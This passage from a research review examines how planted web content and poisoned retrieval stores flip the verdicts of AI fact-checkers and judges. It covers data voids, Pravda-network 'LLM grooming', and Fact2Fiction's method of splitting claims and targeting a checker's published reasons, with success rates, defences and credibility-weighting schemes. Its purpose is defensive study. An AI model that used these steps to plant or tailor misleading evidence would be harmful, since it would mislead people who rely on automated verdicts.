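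Guerra and colleagues did not compare voids with well-covered topics, because success varied so much between voids that a fair comparison would need a different design. They did tie one false claim to a heavily reported story, the Jeffrey Epstein case, and the planted content appeared in one of nine responses. This suggests that planting evidence is harder on well-covered topics, but one page is too little to establish that.

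### Russian-linked sites: flooding or voids?

The best-known real case is a dispute about why chatbots repeat claims from Russian-linked websites. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of websites linked to the Kremlin. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers. Lawfare describes the network as a deliberate attempt to corrupt AI systems. The tactic, now known as LLM grooming, is to flood the web with so many copies of a story that language models absorb it in training or find it when they search.

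Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disagreed. They put 13 prompts based on Pravda claims to four chatbots, several times each and from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), four of which used them to support the claim. They reasoned that if flooding worked, Pravda sites would turn up for all kinds of prompts. Instead, almost all the citations came from narrow prompts that closely matched Pravda stories on topics reliable outlets had not covered. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

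Their test can distinguish a broad flood from a narrow data void, but it can't show who filled the void or why. A propagandist who understands search engines would target subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern of citations. For this reason, the website Riddle argues that the two findings are compatible. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, likewise describes data voids as the likely target of grooming.

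The choice of questions explains much of the difference between the published rates. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions from known data voids. It found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers, including answers that named the source or added a warning. Claude stated the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48%, or roughly 20% and 34% of all answers. The shares of all answers are the fairer comparison with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found.

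One of its questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Mistral answered it eight times, and the answers ranged from no evidence for the claim to a flat statement that it was true. A judge that searches and rules only once could return any of these answers. The Global Disinformation Index also gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim was similar in the two conditions (10 and 13), though the sample is too small to rule out an effect. Blocking known unreliable sites does not add the reliable sources that are missing from the results, and other sites may carry the same story.

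A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), found a pattern that neither explanation predicts. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about the 2026 Latvian election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most were to openly Russian state media and institutions, usually on well-documented topics, and the citations did not increase as the election approached. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern more to how assistants retrieve sources in each language than to any coordinated campaign. The answers were generally factual, but they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. A judge that can search in several languages may find different evidence depending on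 the language it uses, even on a well-covered subject.

Deliberate flooding has still been reported. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (October 2026) describes the website of a fake American think tank that published about 100 reports in nine days, in what *The Guardian* called an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. According to a researcher at the Quincy Institute, an advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The spending shows that somebody expects flooding to work, but not that any chatbot changed its answers.

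### Why a judge of unusual actions often searches in a void

A judge can draw on decades of research by people with no stake in the answer when it has to decide whether roundabouts reduce accidents, but if the question is whether one town's roundabout worked, it will find a handful of pages, and the council or the builder probably wrote most of them. The more unusual the action, the less there is to find. If the council had instead closed the junction to cars on alternate days, the judge might not even find a similar case elsewhere to compare it with.

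Such questions also resemble the voids that Guerra and colleagues made on purpose. The outcome is recent, so claims about it can appear before reliable figures do, as with breaking news. A new kind of action often has a new name, chosen by the people who promote it. The researchers assumed that an attacker had already persuaded the user to search for the planted term, perhaps through a forum post. An attacker who targets a judge can skip that step, because the judge will probably search for the builder's brand name for the design if it is part of the case.

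Judges that search only when they are unsure, like the one Badshah and colleagues built, run into voids even more often. Language models learn much of what they know from the web, so the questions they can't answer from memory, apart from those about recent events, tend to be ones that few web pages cover.

So for a judge of unusual actions, the success rates on invented topics may be a better guide than the lower rates on familiar ones. They probably still overstate the danger somewhat, because a real action leaves traces that an invented concept does not. For example, the police record collisions at the new roundabout whether or not anyone writes about them online. But the judge can find those records only if someone publishes them and its search uses the same name for the junction as the police do.

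## How often can planted evidence flip a fact-checking judge?

Researchers have studied automated fact-checkers more closely than any other retrieval-based judges. These systems take a claim, search for evidence and return a verdict such as "supported" or "refuted", usually with written reasons. That makes them a better guide to the roundabout judge than systems that answer trivia questions or recommend restaurants.

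Attacks on fact-checkers predate the current models. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), Du and colleagues showed in 2022 that a checker's accuracy fell further as they added more machine-written disinformation to its evidence. In 2023, Abdelnabi and Fritz used small language models to write support for claims that the genuine evidence refuted or left open. The survey lists Fact2Fiction as the first attack on agent-based fact-checkers that break a claim into parts.

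### How DEFAME and InFact check a claim

InFact turns a claim into a list of questions, searches for evidence on each one, answers them in order and combines the answers into a verdict. It won the 2024 shared task on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, with a score of 63% (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). A claim counts towards that score only if the verdict is right and the evidence is good enough.

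DEFAME comes from the same team but has no fixed list of questions. The system plans its searches, runs them, summarises the results, reasons through the claim, picks a verdict and writes a justification (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024, *DEFAME*). If the verdict is "not enough information", it goes back to planning with what it has learned, for up to three rounds. On claims newer than GPT-4o's training data, DEFAME running on GPT-4o was right 69.7% of the time, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o alone.

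DEFAME's stopping rule is also a weakness. It searches again only when it lacks evidence, so a planted text that appears to settle the matter ends the search. Braun and colleagues found that premature verdicts were one of its common errors even without an attacker. DEFAME also has no source credibility ratings, and relies on varied sources and the search engine's own checks.

### Why splitting a claim helps

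In *FACT2FICTION*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the protection with the false claim that Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. An attacker who targets the whole claim might plant a text in which Connery's friends confirm that he wrote the letter. But an agent may also search for the kind of source that first published the story. The planted text matches that query poorly and doesn't answer it. The genuine evidence answers it by showing that the story came from Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple.

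He and colleagues used the PoisonedRAG attack to plant texts equal to 8% of the genuine evidence for each claim. The attack reversed 57.4% of verdicts from a simple checker that searches once with the whole claim, 45.3% from InFact and 42.4% from DEFAME.

InFact and DEFAME seem to resist planted texts in different ways. Planted texts made up 88.1% of what the simple checker retrieved and 63.2% of what InFact retrieved, so InFact's narrower questions kept many of them out. For DEFAME the share was 83.9%, nearly as high as for the simple checker, yet the planted texts reversed its verdict much less often, presumably because they did not address the specific points it was checking.

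### An attack that splits the claim too

Fact2Fiction removes this advantage by breaking up the claim in the same way. The attacker wants to reverse a correct verdict, so that a false claim is supported or a true one is refuted. The attacker knows nothing about the checker's design, retriever or language model, but can submit the claim, read the verdict and the reasons for it, and then add texts to the store.

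One AI agent plans the attack in four steps:

1. It splits the claim into as many as ten sub-questions.
2. It plans a false answer to each one that contradicts the checker's published reasons and is consistent with the other false answers.
3. It scores each sub-question from 0 to 10 by its importance to those reasons, and divides the planted texts accordingly.
4. It predicts up to five search queries for each sub-question.

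With m texts to plant, sub-question k, whose score is w_k, receives

m_k = m · w_k / Σ w_s, rounded to a whole number,

where the sum runs over all the sub-questions. Suppose an attacker has eight texts about the roundabout, and scores collision figures 8, traffic levels 6 and residents' opinions 2. Those topics receive four, three and one texts. A second agent then writes the texts, each at most 30 words long, and puts one of the predicted queries in front of each.

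He and colleagues give an example of how an attacker can use a fact-checker's published reasons. The claim is that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening, and the checker refutes it because the bill lets people grow food for themselves and trade it. An attacker who hasn't read those reasons might plant a text saying that the bill restricts gardening, but one who has can contradict them by inventing strict registration rules for sharing and trading food.

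### Results on AVeriTeC

The test used 500 AVeriTeC claims. AVeriTeC provides each claim with its own store of texts found through Google, 823 on average. For each checker, He and colleagues kept only the claims that it had correctly supported or refuted before the attack, which left 269 for DEFAME, 274 for InFact and 265 for the simple checker. All three checkers and the attack ran on GPT-4o-mini.

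If y is the correct verdict, y′ its opposite and v the verdict after the attack, the three measures are:

- **Attack success rate:** the share of claims with v = y′, an exact reversal.
- **System fail rate:** the share of claims with v ≠ y, which also includes "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence".
- **Successful injection rate:** the share of all retrieved texts that were planted.

| Checker | Attack | Planted texts, relative to genuine ones | Exact reversal | Any wrong verdict | Planted share of retrieved texts |
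|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFAME | PoisonedRAG | 1% | 33.5% | 47.6% | 65.6% |
| | | 8% | 42.4% | 53.9% | 83.9% |
| | Fact2Fiction | 1% | 42.4% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| | | 8% | 63.6% | 74.7% | 95.1% |
| InFact | PoisonedRAG | 1% | 35.8% | 53.6% | 24.7% |
| | | 8% | 45.3% | 64.2% | 63.2% |
| | Fact2Fiction | 1% | 46.0% | 65.3% | 25.4% |
| | | 8% | 59.9% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Simple | PoisonedRAG | 1% | 42.4% | 63.4% | 69.1% |
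| | | 8% | 57.4% | 70.6% | 88.1% |
| | Fact2Fiction | 1% | 43.4% | 68.3% | 68.1% |
| | | 8% | 65.7% | 85.3% | 97.5% |

Splitting the claim gives little or no protection against exact reversals by Fact2Fiction. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack reversed about as many verdicts from DEFAME and InFact as from the simple checker.

The content of the planted texts matters as well as their number. PoisonedRAG at 8% and Fact2Fiction at 1% both reversed 42.4% of DEFAME's verdicts, but PoisonedRAG's texts made up 83.9% of the retrieved evidence and Fact2Fiction's only 64.8%. Planted texts reversed 46.0% of InFact's verdicts when they made up only a quarter of the retrieved evidence. Another 19.3% of InFact's verdicts changed to "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to prevent a finding.

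The attack is larger than the 1% figure suggests. With 823 genuine texts, 1% means about eight planted texts for every claim, and each search returns only five texts. Posting eight may not be a serious obstacle, though, because an attacker can cheaply hire someone to do it.

Some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs, because He and colleagues selected claims that the checkers had got right once and did not rerun them without planted texts. At 1%, a crude attack that planted only a statement of the false position reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's, so chance probably accounts for no more than that. Small differences between attacks may also be unreliable, because He and colleagues report 33.5% in one table and 25.2% in another for PoisonedRAG against DEFAME at 1% with the same models.

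### What published reasons give away

An attacker can use the judge's reasons to decide what to contradict and where to concentrate the planted texts. He and colleagues removed each use separately. With 1% planted, success fell by 1.5 percentage points against DEFAME and 2.6 against InFact when the false answers no longer drew on the reasons. It fell by 7.8 and 12.4 points when the attack spread its texts evenly over the sub-questions. An attacker with few texts therefore gains most from learning which sub-question decides the verdict. With 8% planted, an even spread lowered success by only 4.0 and 3.0 points, because there were enough texts to cover every sub-question.

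Predicting the search queries mattered more at 8%. When the attack put the whole claim in front of each text instead of predicted queries, as PoisonedRAG does, its success rate fell from 63.6% to 49.4% against DEFAME and from 59.9% to 47.8% against InFact. Hiding the checker's reasons would not stop an attacker from predicting queries, because that step doesn't depend on them.

Keeping the reasons secret would probably protect a judge less than the 12.4 points suggest. An attacker who can't read them doesn't have to spread the texts evenly, and could often guess from the claim which point matters most. DEFAME's code is also public, so an attacker could run a copy and read the reasons it gives. But every version of the attack used the reasons in at least one of the two ways, so their full value to an attacker is unknown.

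Hiding the reasons also deprives readers of the justification for a verdict. Braun and colleagues asked people to rate fact-checking reports on 36 claims, and the raters found that DEFAME's reports justified their verdicts significantly better than GPT-4o's reasoning from memory. Reasons can also expose an attack, because a reader who sees that a verdict depends on an unfamiliar page can check that page.

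In the roundabout example, the judge rules that the roundabout made the junction safer because the council's revised report shows 8 injury collisions in the first full year, against an average of 12 before, and nothing suggests that traffic fell. The councillor who voted against the roundabout reads this and, without disputing the council's figures, plants a page describing a survey in which traffic at the junction fell by a third. Collisions also fell by a third, so if the survey were real, the risk per vehicle would be unchanged. Even a judge that trusts the council over every other source could change its verdict, because the council has published nothing about traffic.

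The judge could withhold its reasons until the verdict is final, then publish them with saved copies of the evidence. People could still check the ruling, but the councillor would learn what to contradict too late to affect the outcome. This works less well for a judge that rules on many similar cases, since its reasons in one case help an attacker prepare for the next.

### Paraphrasing and filters

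He and colleagues tried three defences with 1% planted. The first gave the checker a reworded version of the claim the attacker had targeted. The second sorted the retrieved texts into two clusters by similarity and discarded the denser one, because PoisonedRAG's texts tend to resemble each other closely.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG on DEFAME | Fact2Fiction on DEFAME | PoisonedRAG on InFact | Fact2Fiction on InFact |
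|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 42.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |
| Paraphrasing the claim | 34.2% | 39.4% | 35.4% | 39.4% |
| Clustering | 10.0% | 26.0% | 13.9% | 26.6% |

Paraphrasing did little. He and colleagues call current defences ineffective, but clustering prevented about four in ten of Fact2Fiction's reversals. Clustering worked better against PoisonedRAG, probably because Fact2Fiction's texts address several sub-questions and so vary more. Even with clustering, both checkers gave a wrong verdict of some kind on about 47% of claims under Fact2Fiction.

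The third defence was a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model predicts poorly. It can catch garbled strings, but Fact2Fiction's texts are ordinary prose, and their perplexity scores overlapped heavily with those of genuine evidence. He and colleagues did not measure how many verdicts such a filter would prevent from being flipped.

Other filters also do badly against fluent text. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (Qazi, McCrae and Nasir, 2026) tested a filter called RAGDefender on false evidence written by a language model. It caught only 27% to 38%, though its developers had reported 94% detection. The paper's own filter, GLAD, caught 70% to 86% by removing the retrieved texts least like the others in meaning and vocabulary. GLAD discards ten texts out of twenty, so removing texts at random would have caught about half. Qazi and colleagues planted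 false evidence only in the data used to train a small classifier, not in what the classifier read when tested, and their attacker did not know about the filter.

GLAD flags text that stands apart from the rest, while the clustering defence flags the texts that look most alike. In the attack on DEFAME, planted texts already made up about 65% of the retrieved evidence at 1%, so a filter like GLAD might discard the genuine texts instead.

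### Would a stronger judge hold up?

GPT-4o-mini was already a small model when He and colleagues used it. When DEFAME ran on the larger DeepSeek-V3 instead, Fact2Fiction reversed 25.5% of verdicts at 1% and 46.6% at 8%, and results with Gemini 2.0 Flash were almost the same. A better model helps the judge considerably, but it also helps the attacker. When DeepSeek-V3 wrote the planted texts and DEFAME stayed on GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate rose to 50.9% at 1% and 70.6% at 8%.

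No one has published a Fact2Fiction test on the strongest current models, but related experiments suggest they could also be fooled. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), agents searched an invented collection of articles. One false article at the top of the search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though the true sources were still available and there was no limit on searches.

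In *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), one model drafted false evidence, another checked it for conflicts with common knowledge, and a third rewrote it to remove them. GPT-5 then rated its belief in false claims from 1 to 5. For the most subtle claims, its average rating rose from 1.94 without evidence to 3.91 after three rounds of rewriting. With false evidence from an earlier method, the average was 1.72. GPT-5 couldn't search for other evidence, so the test shows how persuasive polished evidence can be but doesn't measure how often a judge that searches would accept it.

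Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, did let newer models search. They planted pages promoting invented brands and counted how often agents recommended a brand after seeing one of its pages. Some pages only asserted the brand's quality, while others added invented ratings, certificates and reports. They ran each test with an ordinary prompt and with one that warned about manipulated content.

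| Model | Assertion only | With invented support | Assertion only, warned | With invented support, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 18.8% |

Across ten models, agents independently checked a brand in only about 2% of runs, and in about 17% when warned. Bi and colleagues counted a check as independent if the agent searched for the brand specifically and then read a new page that the attacker had not written. The agents were giving shopping advice, and there was no genuine page showing that the brands were fake. A judge should check more often because it has been asked to test a claim, but it would likewise find no genuine page showing that an invented traffic survey was fake.

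Fact2Fiction is also limited because He and colleagues put the texts straight into the store. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) argues that attackers can rarely control the sources of a checker that searches the open web, so its attack rewords the claim instead. The live-web tests described earlier show that outsiders can get pages cited, although mostly on subjects with little competing material. AVeriTeC's claims had already attracted fact-checkers, so many of them are probably better covered than a subject like a small-town roundabout.

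Real attackers can also use methods that Fact2Fiction leaves out. *GPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes genuine articles with altered names, dates or quantities in its benchmark for fact-checkers. In the roundabout example, an attacker could copy the council's report and change one collision figure, keeping the style and apparent origin of the original.

### Assistants that check what they read

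Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that every AI agent should do some fact-checking of its own, because neither people nor language models can reliably detect lies from wording alone. Under this proposal, an agent would choose which claims are worth checking, look for other evidence, investigate the source, decide what to believe and explain the decision.

Schlichtkrull gave 19 models 60 invented cases in which a search had returned a misleading document, and asked them whether to include it in a summary for the user. Without a fact-check of the document or a warning about its source, the models included between 61.7% and 98.3% of the documents. Claude Opus 4, for example, included 65.0%. That fell to 33.3% with the fact-check, 6.7% with the warning instead, and 3.3% with both. With both, 18 of the 19 models included 10% or less.

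These results show what an agent can do when given a good fact-check. A judge has to produce the fact-check itself, and Fact2Fiction attacks that step. In the roundabout case, the judge would have to find out whether anyone independent of the planted page had counted the traffic.

Telling the judge to be more critical is not enough. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested research agents with poisoned datasets and found that much of the apparent benefit of a critical prompt came from agents retrieving the data less often, in 76.7% of runs compared with 90.7% with a minimal prompt. In *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised concerns about all the data, both poisoned and clean, when asked a general question about the quality of the evidence. GPT-5-mini raised concerns about 96.7% of each. When the prompt named the exact attack and the models fetched the data through a tool,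 they caught 96.7% to 100% of the poisoned cases, but developers seldom know in advance which attack to name.

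## How much weight should a source get, and do credibility-weighting methods help?

A judge that can't recognise a planted document can still allow for the chance that it is reading one by giving each document less weight in the verdict. A short calculation is enough to find the right weight.

### What one page is worth

Suppose the judge has to decide whether the roundabout did any harm, and it retrieves a page reporting that there was none. An honest source reports "no harm" with probability 0.9 if there was none and with probability 0.2 if there was some, since honest people overlook things. A planted page always reports "no harm". Let p be the probability that a retrieved page is a planted one. The judge should multiply its odds of no harm by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this report if there was no harm divided by its probability if there was:

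LR = [(1 − p) × 0.9 + p] / [(1 − p) × 0.2 + p]

In each bracket, the first term covers an honest page and the second a planted one.

| Probability that the page is a planted one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of no harm, starting from 50% | Likelihood ratio if honest sources never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 82% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 4.33 | 81% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.25 | 76% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 61% | 2 |

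The last column replaces 0.9 with 1 and 0.2 with 0, which leaves 1/p. No source can have a higher ratio, because the top of the fraction is never more than 1 and the bottom is never less than p. This limit matters most for the most accurate sources. An official record that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there was harm, has a ratio of 99 if the judge knows the page is genuine, but only 9.1 if there is a one in ten chance that somebody planted it.

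The formula treats a planted page as equally likely whether or not the roundabout did harm, but a builder whose roundabout did no harm has little need to plant one. If the probability of a planted page is 0.1 without harm and 0.3 with harm, the ratio falls from 3.25 to 2.07.

If only the builder might plant pages, a page that reports harm keeps its full weight. The builder wants a favourable verdict and wouldn't plant it, so it must come from an honest source, and it multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.1, or 8, whatever the value of p. But the councillor who voted against the roundabout has a motive to plant reports of harm, so the judge has to consider who would gain from each report.

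### Five pages that agree

Suppose the judge finds five pages that all report no harm, with p at 0.1. If each page is honest or planted independently of the others, the judge can multiply their five likelihood ratios of 3.25 to get about 363. That raises the probability of no harm from 50% to 99.7%.

But someone who plants one page can usually plant five. If one attacker wrote either all five pages or none of them, the ratio is:

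[(1 − p) × 0.9⁵ + p] / [(1 − p) × 0.2⁵ + p] ≈ 6.3

The same five pages now raise the probability of no harm only to 86%, because the limit of 1/p (10 here) applies to all five together.

Agreement among pages strengthens the case for "no harm" only up to three pages, where the likelihood ratio peaks at 7.1. With ten pages, it falls to 4.1. Even if there was no harm, ten honest sources would all report "no harm" only 35% of the time, because each is wrong one time in ten. If a judge starts from even odds on whether there was harm, ten unanimous pages raise the probability that one attacker wrote all of them from 10% to 39%.

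Honest sites also copy text, but however many news sites reprint a press release, the judge still has only one report, and the ratio stays at 3.25. The judge should therefore count original sources rather than the pages that repeat them. The language models that Schuster and colleagues tested were instead swayed by a second copy.

### Working out who copied whom

Database researchers were working on this problem long before language models could search the web. They call it truth discovery, or deciding which of several conflicting values is right without knowing in advance which sources are reliable. A typical method weights each source by how often it agrees with the currently accepted values, uses those weights to choose the accepted values again, and repeats. Copies distort this process because each one adds a vote but no information.

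*Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) explains how shared mistakes can reveal copying. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sources give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one source copies everything from the other, those figures become 80% and 20%. A shared right answer therefore raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 1.25, while a shared wrong answer raises them by a factor of 50. Partial copying can also show up as a noticeable difference between a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source and its accuracy on the rest.

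Using shared mistakes to detect copying requires knowing the right answers, which are hard to identify without knowing which sources copied. Methods usually handle this by estimating the true values, the accuracy of the sources and the copying between them in turn, repeating until the estimates settle. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) describes DEPEN (2009), the first Bayesian method to allow for copying. It starts from a majority vote, computes how likely each pair of sources is to be dependent, and gives less weight to the votes of probable copiers.

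Models that detect copying between sources make strong simplifying assumptions. The one in *Data Fusion* (2015) considers only direct copying, rules out mutual copying, and treats copying between one pair of sources as independent of copying between any other pair. An attacker who posts one story through five accounts breaks the last assumption. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the approach stops working when a source copies from an accurate one, because the two share few mistakes that would reveal the copying.

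Planted pages are probably harder to catch this way than copied databases, because they may share nothing except the disputed claim, and one shared item is weak evidence of copying. If planted pages outnumber honest ones, the initial majority vote also favours the attacker. However, a judge can use clues that a database of bare values doesn't contain, such as wording, links and posting times. If three pages report that traffic at the junction fell by exactly 34% and none links to a survey, the judge should treat them as one report and look for the survey.

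### Weights that somebody supplies

A judge has to get a credibility weight for a source before it can apply one. Much of the published work focuses on applying the weights, and tests this using credibility labels that the researchers supplied and knew to be correct.

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put the weight in the prompt, where each document carries the label high, medium or low. They call the approach credibility-aware generation. The label combines three things: the document's relevance R and the reliability of its source S, each on three levels, and the time T between its publication and the question:

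credibility = min(max(R − ⌊T / threshold⌋, 1), S)

A document loses one level each time its age passes another multiple of the threshold, and its label is never higher than its source's level. The drawback for a judge is that a council's table of collisions gets a low label if it matches the query poorly, no matter how reliable the council is.

Without extra training, some models benefited from the labels much more than others. The test used 480 news questions with four answer options each, and three quarters of the articles in the prompt were fake. With labels, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 40.8%, but LLaMA-2-13B's rose only from 20.4% to 22.7%. Pan and colleagues therefore trained models on about 15,000 examples in which GPT-3.5 had explained the correct answer by referring to the labels. After this training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters reached 61.3%, while the standard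 instruction-tuned version scored 31.5% with the same labels.

Every fake article in that test had the label "low", because the researchers knew which articles a model had written. They measured the effect of imperfect labels only for relevance, on three question sets without planted documents. The average accuracy of their LLaMA-based 7-billion-parameter model was 14.4 percentage points higher with perfect labels than with labels based on a retriever's scores.

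Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, changed the model's attention instead. When a language model produces a word, each of its many attention heads spreads a fixed total of weight over the earlier text. CrAM shifts that weight away from doubtful documents. It first rescales the credibility scores S, so that document i, with score s_i, gets:

s̄_i = (s_i − min S) / (max S − min S)

It then multiplies the attention on each document by this number and rescales the results to add up to 1. It does this only in the heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, Deng and colleagues took 100 questions, each with one false document, and applied the change to one head at a time. They measured each head's contribution as the fall in the probability of the false document's answer, P₀ − P₁.

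In the main test, the model read four passages from Wikipedia, each with a credibility score of 10, and one false document with a score of 1. On Natural Questions, Llama3-8B answered 33.1% of questions correctly without the false document and 16.0% with it. Putting the scores in the prompt raised accuracy to 29.9%, and CrAM raised it to 36.9%, higher than without the false document. Deng and colleagues suggest that the false documents revealed some right answers by denying them, as in the claim that the first winner of the physics Nobel Prize was not Röntgen but Einstein.

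The older Llama2-13B gained almost nothing from scores in the prompt, moving from 11.9% to 12.5%, but reached 33.6% with CrAM. If newer models continue to make better use of written scores, developers will have less need to alter the models' attention, which requires access to their internals. The rescaling also always reduces the lowest score to 0, even if that score is respectable, a side effect that isn't apparent when scores take only two values. With scores of 9 for the council's report, 8 for the newspaper and 7 for a resident's letter, the weights become 1, 0.5 and 0.

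A weight can also act earlier, when the system decides which documents the model will read. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the query by a number for its type of source:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × λ(s)

They set λ by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated content and 0.30 for AI-generated text. Their store held 120 health documents, ten of them planted. Over ten queries, the share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72.

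The effect on planted documents was much smaller. Their share of the top five fell from 0.32 to 0.28. It fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. Ten queries are too few to establish that the drop is real, and the conditions were favourable because every planted document was honestly labelled as coming from a user or an AI system. Documents with a false, more respectable label were harder to keep out. The larger gain in relevance does not show that the top five became more truthful, because a document only had to be on the right topic to count as relevant. Nobody tested whether a model gave better answers with the new top five.

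### Weights estimated from agreement

Some methods need no labels, because they estimate reliability from how far sources agree. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that keeps each source's documents separate and has a language model answer the same check questions from each source in turn. It estimates reliability in a loop:

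1. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
2. For each question, the system accepts the answer with the largest total weight behind it.
3. A source's reliability w is the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, leaving out questions it could not answer.
4. With N sources, its new weight is N × w − 1, and the system returns to step 2 until the weights settle.

To answer a real question, the system starts with the most reliable source and works down the list until four sources have given a relevant answer, then takes a weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, this cut model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

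Hwang and colleagues tested the system with nine simulated sources, some right 90% of the time and the others 10%. When seven of the nine were unreliable, Llama3-8B answered 55.8% of Natural Questions correctly using the system's estimates of source reliability, compared with 32.7% under an equal vote. Using each source's true reliability instead gave the same score of 55.8%.

Agreement could identify two good sources among seven bad ones because the bad sources did not coordinate. Each bad source picked its wrong answer at random from nine options, so two bad sources that were both wrong agreed only one time in nine, while the good sources usually agreed with each other.

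A single attacker would make all seven planted sources give the same answer. They would win every vote by seven to two, so each would get a reliability of 1 and a weight of 9 × 1 − 1 = 8. An honest source would match them only on the roughly 9% of questions where both were right, so its weight would be about −0.2. The method would therefore favor the attacker's answers and count an honest source's vote slightly against the answer it supports. A developer could reduce this risk by including check questions with known answers and merging sources that appear to share an origin.

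Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, estimated credibility from the documents retrieved for a single question, so no source needs a track record. They used weak supervision, a technique that combines many unreliable signals in place of human labels. An embedding model turns each document into a vector. The method then imagines a true document that nobody has seen, and scores each real one by how close it should be to that document. If δ_ij is the expected squared distance between documents i and j, the distance between document i and the true document follows from any three documents:

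distance_i = ½ (δ_ij + δ_ik − δ_jk)

A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its estimated distance from the true document. Suppose documents 1 and 2 are 2 apart, and document 3 is 5 away from each of them. The estimated distances from the true document are then 1, 1 and 4, so the scores are 1, 1 and 0.25. This is the right result if documents 1 and 2 are the council's report and an accurate newspaper story. But if they are two versions of a planted page, the method gives each of them four times the weight of document 3, the genuine one.

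Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst's scores can go wrong when more than half of the retrieved documents are unreliable, but argue that this is rare in practice. It is rare in ordinary searches, but PoisonedRAG deliberately fills most of the top five results with planted documents. CrEst treats similarity between documents as a sign of credibility, while the clustering defence against Fact2Fiction treats it as a sign of planting. Neither rule is safe by itself, because planted documents can resemble each other and so can honest reports of the same event.

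On ordinary search results, CrEst's credibility scores brought modest gains. Converting them into labels in the prompt raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 59.7% to 64.3% on Natural Questions and from 43.0% to 50.0% on HotpotQA, but Gemma 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 26.6% to 22.6%. In a further test, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a similar word in up to 80% of the documents. CrEst still did better than a method that has the model reason about each document's relevance. But changing one word barely changes a document's vector, so the credibility scores may not explain that result.

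### Given and estimated scores in the same test

In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran several methods twice on the same questions, first with the correct scores of 10 and 1, then with scores from a language model, GLM-4-Flash. Each question required combining facts from several documents and came with one false document.

Their own method breaks the documents into short facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934". The scoring model rates each fact from 0 to 10 for credibility, and the system combines that rating with the fact's relevance to the current step of the question:

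reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility, with α = 0.4

A second model links the most reliable facts into chains of reasoning. The system then answers either from the chains alone or from the documents that the facts came from. These are the results for Llama3-8B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, as the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one:

| Method | Given scores | Estimated scores |
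|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Dropping low-scoring documents | not tested | 38.6% |
| CrAM | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from the facts | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, answering from the documents | 55.1% | 32.3% |

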